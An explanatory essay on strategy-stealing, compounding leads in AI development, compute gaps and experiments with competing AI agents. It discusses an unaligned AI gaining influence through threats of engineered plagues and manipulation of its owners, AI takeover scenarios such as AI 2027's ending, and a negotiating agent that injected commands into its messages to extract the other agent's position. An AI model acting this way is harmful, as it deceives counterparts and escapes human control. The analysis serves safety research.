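Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this to a world where people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one with goals people don't share, controls the other 1%. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money but not with a factory that can only make paperclips.

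For people to keep their 99%, several things have to be true:

- The total is fixed, so nobody can destroy part of it or gain from threatening to.
- What a group gets depends on what it does, not on who it is or where it stands.
- The larger side can find a policy as good as its rival's.
- The larger side can act as 99 groups, each as well organized as the rival.
- The influence it gains this way is useful for its own aims.

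The second premise rules out most advantages of position. Taylor points out that the best way to gather resources depends on facts such as location, so a rival would have to copy a method for turning its own situation into a plan. A landlocked country gains nothing from copying its neighbour's shipyards. It could copy the neighbour's method of finding the cheapest trade route, but it still wouldn't have a port.

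Christiano admits there is no clean argument for the assumption but considers it a plausible default. If an unaligned AI finds a way to make money, an aligned one can do exactly the same, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Some strategies, such as dealing only with people who share your values, work better when those values are common. A majority can copy these strategies from a minority, but not the other way round. Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail.

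### Goals that are easier to pursue or spread

The most important failure on the list is AI alignment. If every highly capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would greatly help someone who wanted paperclips but would be a terrible plan for everyone else.

Institutions have a similar problem, because a large organization may be easier to run well when its aim is easy to measure. A society could end up working to raise sales figures because the groups that pursue them outgrow the rest. Christiano worries less about this, since companies today use most of their influence to pay shareholders and employees. Persuasion is a third case, because if some values are easier to argue for than others, their supporters can win converts with arguments that wouldn't work for anyone else.

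Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) turns the idea into a test of a single AI system or training method. The test ranks all possible actions by how well they serve a goal. A system that does as well as a random pick from the best eighth of them has −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of optimization power for that goal. A training method passes if the systems it produces have about the same optimization power for every goal people might want to give them.

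Suppose a system can apply 20 bits of optimization to raising Google's profits but only 10 to leaving the world in a good state. It finds one-in-a-million actions for the first aim and one-in-a-thousand actions for the second. Hubinger imagines Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with an obedient AI like this. Pichai cares about both aims, but he might give the system more and more power to make money, perhaps because competitors are doing the same, and he would then achieve less of the other aim. An AI can therefore do what its owner asks and still advance some of the owner's values more than others.

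Values can also change without any rival pushing them. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them. Christiano calls this the most obvious way the assumption has failed historically, but he is roughly ten times less worried about it than about other kinds of drift, partly because later generations may be wiser. He also lists the possibility that we live in a simulation, in which case some of our influence might depend on how the simulators react to us, which needn't be related to who has the most resources here.

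### Owners who are easier to harm

An AI that only wants paperclips doesn't need food, clean air or protection from disease as people do, so it could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. An aligned AI would have more to defend, because it has to keep its owners alive and keep asking them what they want. Christiano notes that machines could also be the more vulnerable side, because they depend on complicated infrastructure that may be even more fragile than an ecosystem.

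Attacking by manipulation takes fewer resources. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can defeat it by changing what the owner wants. Owners could protect themselves by cutting off contact with the outside world, but most people want to keep talking to each other.

These asymmetries should be much smaller between two companies or two countries. Both have human owners who can fall ill or be deceived, so a plague endangers the side that releases it as much as its target, unless the releasing side has a vaccine.

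### Risks that only one side will take

Taylor's game has a fixed total, but a real contest can destroy the prize. Whoever minds that destruction least has an advantage, whether they threaten it or are simply reckless.

Suppose two equally strong sides, A and B, are competing for control of a country. Each in turn, starting with A, may concede or make a gamble that has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither does, each has an even chance of winning. B cares only about winning, so it prefers the gamble to waiting. A values winning at 100, a victory for B at 70 and ruin at 0. If A waits, B will gamble, and A can expect 42. Gambling first would be worth 60 to A, and conceding is worth 70. So A concedes, and B wins without taking any risk. Both sides had the same options, but A could only have copied B's recklessness at a cost it wasn't willing to bear. (How threats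 like this affect bargaining belongs with the question of whether equals fight at all.)

Christiano doubts that accidental extinction is a big part of this problem, because extinction seems much easier to cause on purpose. The cryptographer Wei Dai replied in the comments that some people might want to cause extinction, for instance to end all suffering, and could build AIs to do it. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

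The law can create a similar asymmetry. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that hostile AI can break laws that defensive AI has to follow, and might need to win in only one area, such as biological weapons, to defeat the whole defence. It recommends several layers of protection, so that an attack that gets through one may fail at the next. Governments can also narrow the gap by giving defenders more legal freedom, but they usually change the law more slowly than an attacker can act.

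Even without threats, copying protects a side's share better than it protects the prize. Suppose two equal sides compete for something worth 100 under Tullock's formula with r = 1. A chooses its spending x_A to maximize

100 × x_A / (x_A + x_B) − x_A

Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each chooses the best amount to spend given what the other spends, both spend 25. Each then wins half the time, and together they waste half the prize's value. If B minds each unit of spending only half as much as A does, B spends about 44 and A about 22, and B wins two times out of three. A could match B's spending but would be worse off.

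Two sides that both dislike the waste can agree to waste less. A side that values growth for its own sake has little reason to accept such a deal. How much it gains depends on whether the waste gives it any advantage. Burning far more fuel adds almost no speed to a spacecraft already near the speed of light, although the same fuel could launch more spacecraft.

### Ninety-nine groups that don't get along

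The argument divides people into 99 groups that each do as well as the AI. But real groups also compete with each other, and an AI whose copies all share one goal may waste less effort on infighting. Lukas Finnveden adds in a comment on Christiano's post that simple goals are easier to unite around than complicated ones.

Finnveden also describes a free-rider problem. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and prevents damage of 100, which would fall on each group in proportion to its size. A united group with 99% would pay for the measure because it would save 99. A group with 1% would save only 1, so it lets the others pay and spends its money on growing. If the 99% were instead 99 separate groups of 1% each, none of them would pay for the measure alone either.

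Christiano expects groups with different preferences to get better at reaching efficient agreements over time, since otherwise they would be passing up changes that everyone would prefer. Wei Dai replied that this assumes coordination is easy, at least in the long run. The vervet monkeys described earlier show that even a group with a common interest can fail to bring all its members to a fight.

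### Unequal saving

The last failure on the list is the easiest to put into numbers. People want holidays, hospitals and comfortable homes as well as influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI with 1% of resources invests all of it in future influence and people invest a tenth of their 99%. The AI's share of the influence is then

1 / (1 + 9.9) = 9.2%

Even if both sides invest equally well, the AI ends up with nine times its starting share of resources. If the two sides had started with equal resources, the one that invested everything would have ended up with 91%.

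Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change his basic conclusion, because the assumption still applies to whatever people don't spend on the present. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of the future's value, especially if, after more thought, they would wish they had saved more.

The advantage is also one-time if the difference in saving doesn't last. If both sides earn 5% a year on their wealth, but the AI reinvests all its income and people reinvest a tenth of theirs, the AI's wealth grows by 5% a year and people's by 0.5%. An AI that starts with 1/99 of people's wealth then catches up after about 105 years. The long-lasting institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could keep reinvesting like this for much longer than a century.

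### Wei Dai's chess problem

Wei Dai's main objection is that an unaligned AI can plan decades ahead for its own goal, while an AI that stays under its user's control follows what the user wants. The user may not notice or understand the rival's plan.

Christiano replied that the aligned AI doesn't need to see the rival's plan, because it can use whatever procedure the rival used to find it. Wei Dai answered that the procedure can't be quite the same, because the rival is searching for the best way to reach a fixed long-term goal, while the aligned AI is obedient and has no such goal. Christiano said that the aligned AI would look for a plan that is useful for many long-term goals, and that the assumption is that such plans work about as well as plans made for one goal.

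Wei Dai then asked what happens if the user doesn't recognize the value of something such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that if the user expects the rival's resources to prove more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same resources. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman engine. A player can know that the engine is getting the better squares but be unable to stop it without handing every move to another engine. Christiano had little time to continue, and the exchange ended without agreement.

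A chess player can safely let a computer choose every move because everybody knows what counts as winning. The head of a company who hands over every decision to an AI may find that it has misunderstood the company's aims, or that it is hard to take control back. But keeping control slows the company down. If an AI needs one hour to plan each step and then waits nine hours for approval, a rival whose AI needs no approval can move ten times as fast. The delay gives neither company an advantage if both are equally cautious, but if only one is, its rival gains an advantage that the cautious company understands and chooses not to copy.

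Wei Dai also questioned the plan of gathering influence first and deciding how to use it later, because a side may have to make some decisions before it has done much thinking, however much time has passed. For instance, it might do better by committing itself before working out what others will do. Finnveden replied that only thinking relevant to those decisions should count, so working on better cooling for computers would do no harm.

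### Copying one move late

Real competitors often watch what works and copy it. AI companies can copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, which affects how long a lead lasts. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, studied how much a player loses by imitating its opponent in a repeated, symmetric two-player game. Their imitator switches to the opponent's last action whenever the opponent did better.

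Even an opponent who knows the imitator's rule can exploit it without limit only in games that resemble rock–paper–scissors. In that game, an opponent who has just beaten rock with paper knows that the imitator will play paper next, so it plays scissors. It then plays rock against the imitator's scissors, and continues this way to win every round. Many economic contests lack this circular structure. Duersch and colleagues list price competition, arms races, bargaining and rent seeking, the kind of contest for which Tullock devised his formula.

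This result is surprisingly favorable to imitators, since the rule requires no understanding of the game. But it only limits an imitator's total losses over many rounds, and a single loss may end the contest. A government that learns the value of a surprise attack by suffering one may be unable to launch one of its own. The proof also requires a symmetric game, so it doesn't apply to an imitator that lacks the other side's chips or port.

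### A rough approximation

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true." But the 23 readers of the post who recorded a probability that he is right gave a median of 28%, with a range from 5% to 75%. They chose to take part, so they may not be typical, but they had an unusually detailed list of objections to consider.

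In another comment, the AI researcher Rohin Shah accepted that people would probably keep at least 99% of resources if they started with 99%, had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves. He was less sure how the world would get into that situation, since he usually worries about scenarios in which people deploy AI without solving alignment.

A majority also has options besides copying. Christiano points out that people with 99% of the resources could stop the other 1%. They could tax a rival that saves everything, outlaw a reckless experiment or shut down an unaligned AI. They would have to notice the rival in time and agree to act, which is difficult if the rival hides until it is ready to strike.

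Two equal sides can't stop each other from using a strategy they are unwilling to copy, because neither is a majority. Among three equals, any two could stop the third, but they would first have to agree on which of the three was the threat.

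## Whether early leads grow or fade

A rival that copies a winning strategy usually copies it late. The delay hurts the rival little if the leader makes no progress in the meantime, but a lot if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead.

### How a lucky start can decide a market

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall speculated that if firms get better as they grow, a market will go to "whatever firm first gets a good start." Any of the firms could in principle win, according to *W. Brian Arthur*, a page on the Santa Fe Institute's website. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a 1983 paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur, showed how small accidents can decide which one does.

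In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose customers value their favourite at £9.50 more than the alternative, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds £1 to its value.

- At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B goes up and down at random, like a running count of heads minus tails.
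- If A happens to get 10 buyers ahead, those extra buyers add £10 to its value. That outweighs the £9.50, so people who prefer B start buying A too.
- From then on every customer buys A, and its lead can only grow.

With these numbers, the market takes 100 customers on average to tip, and each technology is equally likely to win. Once A is five buyers ahead, its chance of winning is 75%. If each earlier buyer added £2, a lead of five would be enough to tip the market, which would take 25 customers on average. If the benefit instead stayed at its original size per buyer and stopped growing after the first eight, it could never outweigh a preference worth £9.50, and both technologies would keep selling.

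Arthur (1989) pointed out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that the winner need not be the better technology. Suppose A is worth £10 to its first buyer and gains 10p with each sale, while B starts at £4 and gains 30p. Everyone buys A, although after 40 sales B would have been worth £16, compared with £14 for A.

Economists still argue about how often this happens. IIASA, the Austrian institute where Arthur wrote the 1983 paper, gives two examples, the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape, which beat the technically better Betamax. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed both. They found little reliable evidence that people type faster on the rival Dvorak keyboard, and early VHS tapes could hold a whole film when Betamax tapes couldn't. A critical essay on FindLaw reserves the term lock-in for cases where a better option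 exists, people know about it, and switching to it wouldn't cost much, and few cases meet all three conditions.

The dispute is mostly about whether the winner was worse, which matters less between equals than whether the early leader stays ahead. The record on that is mixed. The page about Arthur cites Facebook against Myspace and Google against Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of a company getting ahead and taking the market. Both winners started later and from behind, like many of the firms that overtook market pioneers. Even a real lock-in can end if everyone moves together. In 1886, railways across the American South shifted one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days to match the gauge used further north.

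AI companies might benefit from a similar feedback loop. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with popular closed models could pull ahead by training on their users' feedback, and that revenue brings in investment. But developers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, so a leading company has to keep competing for them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the programmer Simon Willison tried it the same day with a general-purpose command (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

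### What six months are worth

A head start can also matter without any feedback from customers. If both sides' capacity doubles in the same time, the leader's capacity exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(lead time / doubling time)

With a six-month lead, the leader has 1.4 times its rival's capacity if capacity doubles every year and 64 times if it doubles every month. In Tullock's formula with r = 1, the leader's chance of winning would be 59% in the first case and 98% in the second.

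Real doubling times range from months to decades. National economies have doubled about every 30 years in recent history, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that AI "time horizons" double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need.

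| Doubling time | What grows at about this rate | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | National economies | 1.006 times | 1.01 times |
| 12 months | (for comparison) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 months | New AI computing capacity | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 3.6 months | AI time horizons | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1 month | (for comparison) | 8 times | 64 times |

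None of these leads compounds, because the follower reaches each level six months after the leader did, whether the factor is 1.01 or 64. So a fast doubling time makes a lead more valuable but isn't evidence that the lead is growing. Time horizons are also awkward to use in a contest formula, since a model that can handle tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as strong.

### Decisive advantage without a sudden jump

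In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination." The answer depends largely on how quickly a system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes a few days, a rival three months behind has no time to respond. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through the change at the same time.

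*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead can be decisive even if the change isn't sudden. A "soft takeoff" here is something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have dominated them in the past, a lead of four months to three years might be enough at that pace.

A leader can extend its lead by keeping its ideas secret. Suppose five equal projects each have 20 good ideas a month. If they all publish, each can use 100. If the leader stops publishing but keeps reading the others' work, it still has 100 a month, while each of the others has 80.

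The argument has several weak points. Germany's army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have lacked the trade and supply networks it relied on, so a 30-year technology lead may be worth less than it seems. Leaks could speed up along with research. Followers speed up too. If catching up takes a year of work and AI does that work ten times faster, the follower needs about five weeks, unless it also has to do something AI can't speed up, such as building a chip factory. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls one of the original post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version.

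Tom Davidson's argument for Forethought, a research organization, doesn't involve attacking anyone. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.) In the simplest version, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after t years,

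Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose country A starts with an output of 100 and grows by 5% a year at first, while B starts with 80 and grows by 4%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 400 | 200 | 2 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 333 | 6 |

B is exactly five years behind A throughout. The ratio still explodes, because five years of growth are worth more and more. (The formula goes to infinity in year 20, so real growth would have to depart from it before then.)

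Trade among other countries could keep a leader from outgrowing them. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if the rest of the world traded freely, it would be the larger economy and would grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could raise the country's share to about 70%, a rise comparable to Britain's during the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but an economy that doubles every few weeks would soon recover.

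Davidson has more trouble answering another objection, that followers can copy technology without having to discover it. American AI would be most useful when combined with factories and workers that are mostly in other countries, so much of the new machinery would end up there. A government could block the deals that send technology abroad, but this would make its own companies poorer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. It could then make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

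### "AI 2027" and Buterin's reply

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others, puts many of these ideas into a story. A fictional American company uses its own AI to speed up its research, and a Chinese rival stays close, partly by stealing a model. By late 2027 the American lead is only about two months, but AI has made research on algorithms about 50 times faster, so two months of progress equals roughly eight years at the old pace.

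The story has two endings. In one, the Americans slow down long enough to make their AI's reasoning understandable. In the other, they keep racing because they fear China, and in mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Consensus-1 is the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs, which had made a deal. So even in this ending, the leading AI doesn't defeat its nearest rival, and the decisive advantage is over people.

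Like Davidson, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks that faster-than-exponential growth would widen a lead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that a single great discovery could let whoever makes it take everything. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay much as they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second strongest can install defences such as air filters.

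Buterin uses the plague as an example. Better air might cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold, and a modest boost to people's immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined reduction of 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that below one, so an outbreak would die out. The defences needn't be perfect, because a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking if it already had a good position to lose.

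The plan relies on local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, computers that it can't break into, and people who will listen to a defensive AI. Buterin is optimistic about the computers, because developers with a strong bug-finder can fix a program before they release it. An experiment in November 2026 is evidence against that optimism for now. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that hadn't reached users yet. Spreading strong AI widely helps attackers as well as defenders, and the defenders' fixes don't protect people until they update their browsers.

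Buterin also accepts that defence is unrealistic if one side gets very far ahead. The reply is therefore a good argument about what a small lead can do, but it leaves open whether the lead will stay small.

### How followers catch up

Just knowing that something works saves a follower a lot of effort. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it ran. Davidson thinks this alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, within months.

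Ideas also move with the people who have them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California law stops most employers from preventing staff from joining a competitor. Fewer ideas could spread this way as AI does more of the research, because fewer people would know the important details. Companies are already guarding those details. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

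Followers can also cooperate against a leader that keeps its ideas to itself. If the four other projects in the earlier example share their ideas with each other but not with the leader, each of them has 80 ideas a month, while the leader has only its own 20. This works only if all four keep the agreement, and each would be tempted to sell its ideas to the leader.

The most disputed route to catching up is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed American official saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese AI development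 called it one factor among several. *AI*, by the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), lists it alongside smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

Distillation should keep a follower close behind but doesn't easily put it in front, because the stronger model has to exist first. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Willison notes that this beat three leading American models, all on 53, and trailed only Opus 5.5, on 58. Moonshot must have done more than imitate any one of those three, though it could have learned from several models at once. If American companies blocked distillation and the gap then widened, that would be some evidence for the official's view. But the United States began restricting rented chips at almost the same time, so a wider gap could have either cause.

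### The gaps in late 2026

The lead among the top AI developers keeps changing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place in October 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with Google three points behind. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it by 17 November.

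No company's lead has compounded so far that rivals can't match its public models. But models with similar scores on an index can still differ in ability. On tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies also choose when to release a model, so a company with a large private lead could look equal to its rivals.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon faces no export controls on chips.

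A trend is hard to find because results depend on the test. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months on the Capabilities Index since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag shrank from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and grew afterwards. It also found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

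Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM 5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for earlier open models. The two used different tests, so comparing their results doesn't show whether the gap is now closing or widening.

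Even a constant lag can matter more than it used to. In mid-2025, time horizons were doubling about every seven months, so a model three months behind the leader could handle tasks about three-quarters as long. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model with the same lag can handle tasks only 56% as long.

### Computing capacity

The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate the site's electrical capacity from its visible cooling units, and then how many Huawei chips had probably been installed. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times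 as much computing power.

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is 12 times Horinger's capacity, and the November rule on remote access is meant to end these rentals.

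If capacity grew 2.5 times a year in both countries, a sevenfold gap would amount to about two years of growth. China's best models are only a few months behind, so Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways, such as copying, distilling other models, renting chips or using a larger share of their own chips for training. It is unclear how long they can keep that up. Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

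### Research that speeds itself up

The best evidence that a lead in AI could reinforce itself comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

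An early lead in AI may not compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop in which AI improves AI into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work has to translate into more effective research, and the research has to produce better AI. The pace of progress has already doubled, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would make extra researchers useless. The shortage could still slow progress later.

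Faster research also widens a lead only if the rival doesn't speed up by as much. Suppose A is three months ahead of B and works twice as fast. Six months later A is nine months ahead, measured at B's pace. If both instead work twice as fast as before, B can do the three months' work in six weeks, so A's lead in calendar time halves. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's new model in about a week, so either OpenAI's research had sped up by a similar amount or OpenAI had been holding back a better model.

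## What happens when similar AI agents compete

Unlike the Second World War, a contest between software agents can be rerun. An experimenter can put the same program on both sides, change one thing, and repeat the contest thousands of times. The Stockfish games described earlier used this method to test the effect of moving first in chess. Researchers have since run similar experiments with language models, the systems behind chatbots, acting as buyers, sellers, negotiators and shopkeepers. All of these experiments appear to hold capability fixed, but only some do.

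### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents shop for people. A customer's agent might look for a Mexican restaurant that serves certain dishes and has live music. It searches a list, exchanges messages with the restaurants' agents, and pays for one of the offers they send. The markets had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some smaller open models, and ran each experiment five times.

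The first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. If the order of arrival made no difference, each of the three offers would win about a third of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose between contractors, with the first offer winning 60% of the time and the third 13%. In Tullock's formula with r = 1, the third seller would then need 4.5 times the first seller's effort to have the same chance of winning.

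Being first in the search results mattered much less. In a test with three businesses that differed only in their place in the list, the leading models chose each about equally often. One small model, Qwen3-4B, picked the last business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

A fast seller wins because buyers don't wait to compare offers. This hurt customers more when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Their total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses get more bad early offers, and then accept one.

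A marketplace could probably remove much of the advantage of making the first offer by holding offers for a minute and delivering them together, as a batch auction does with share orders. The models in the study are more than a year old, and newer ones may wait for more offers before choosing.

### Speed limits in StarCraft and Dota

The best-known game-playing systems of the late 2010s raised the question of whether they won by making better decisions or just faster ones. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 10–0 in matches published in January 2019. On average, it took fewer actions per minute than they did, but during fights it could briefly act faster and more precisely than any person. Critics said this advantage decided some of the games.

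DeepMind's next version could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds and had to view the map through a moving camera, as people do. It still ranked above 99.8% of active human players. DeepMind also played a version trained only on human games against itself under different caps, which held capability fixed. The cap DeepMind had chosen did not lower that version's chance of winning. But having learned only from people, it probably played at a human pace and may have had little use for extra actions.

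OpenAI made a similar change to OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2. In 2018 it increased the system's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, roughly human speed, and saw no sign that this changed how the system played. The slower system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019.

These results are very different from those of the London trading races, where a few microseconds decided who got the whole prize. A Dota match lasts most of an hour and involves thousands of small decisions, so reacting a tenth of a second late does little harm each time.

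### Manners and roles in negotiation

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate. These two involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

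Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached deals more often in all the scenarios. In scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points overall. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more.

The two findings are consistent if failed negotiations earn no points. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and gets 50 points from each deal, while a dominant agent closes 60% and gets 60 points. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the dominant one 36, even though the dominant agent gets more from each deal. There may also be a selection effect like the one in the study of wars. If warm agents close difficult negotiations that others would not, their deals will include more low-scoring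 ones.

The agents all used the same model but still differed somewhat in capability, because planning is part of capability and some were instructed to plan better than others. The entry with the best combined results told its agent to work through its goals, price limits and the other side's likely priorities before the talks began. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. Entrants also chose how warm their agents would be, and those who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

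The agent that claimed the most value slipped commands into its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for those terms. This trick would not work on a person. Vaccaro and colleagues also scored how satisfied the opposing agents were, and the trick put the agent in the bottom 4% on this measure.

Bluffing can work between copies of the same model too, even though they differ in little besides how they behave. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) found that an agent could improve its results against a standard GPT-4 by about 20% by pretending to be desperate.

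An agent's role matters as well. In 2024, Tian Xia and colleagues had language models haggle over Amazon products and found that the models were much worse at buying than at selling. Larger models were hardly better buyers than smaller ones. A tournament can cancel out this advantage by having each pair negotiate twice with the roles reversed, as chess players swap colours.

### More agents, or more attempts

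Extra copies help most when they can try different approaches and there is a way to check the results. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested one of DeepSeek's models on a set of real software bugs, with up to 250 attempts at each. A single attempt fixed 15.9% of the bugs, while at least one of 250 attempts succeeded for 56%.

That is a large gain, but five attempts would have fixed 58% of the bugs if each attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing any bug. It took 250 attempts to get a similar result because they tended to fail on the same bugs. The study also had automatic tests to identify correct fixes. On problems without such tests, picking the most common answer brought no further improvement after a few hundred attempts.

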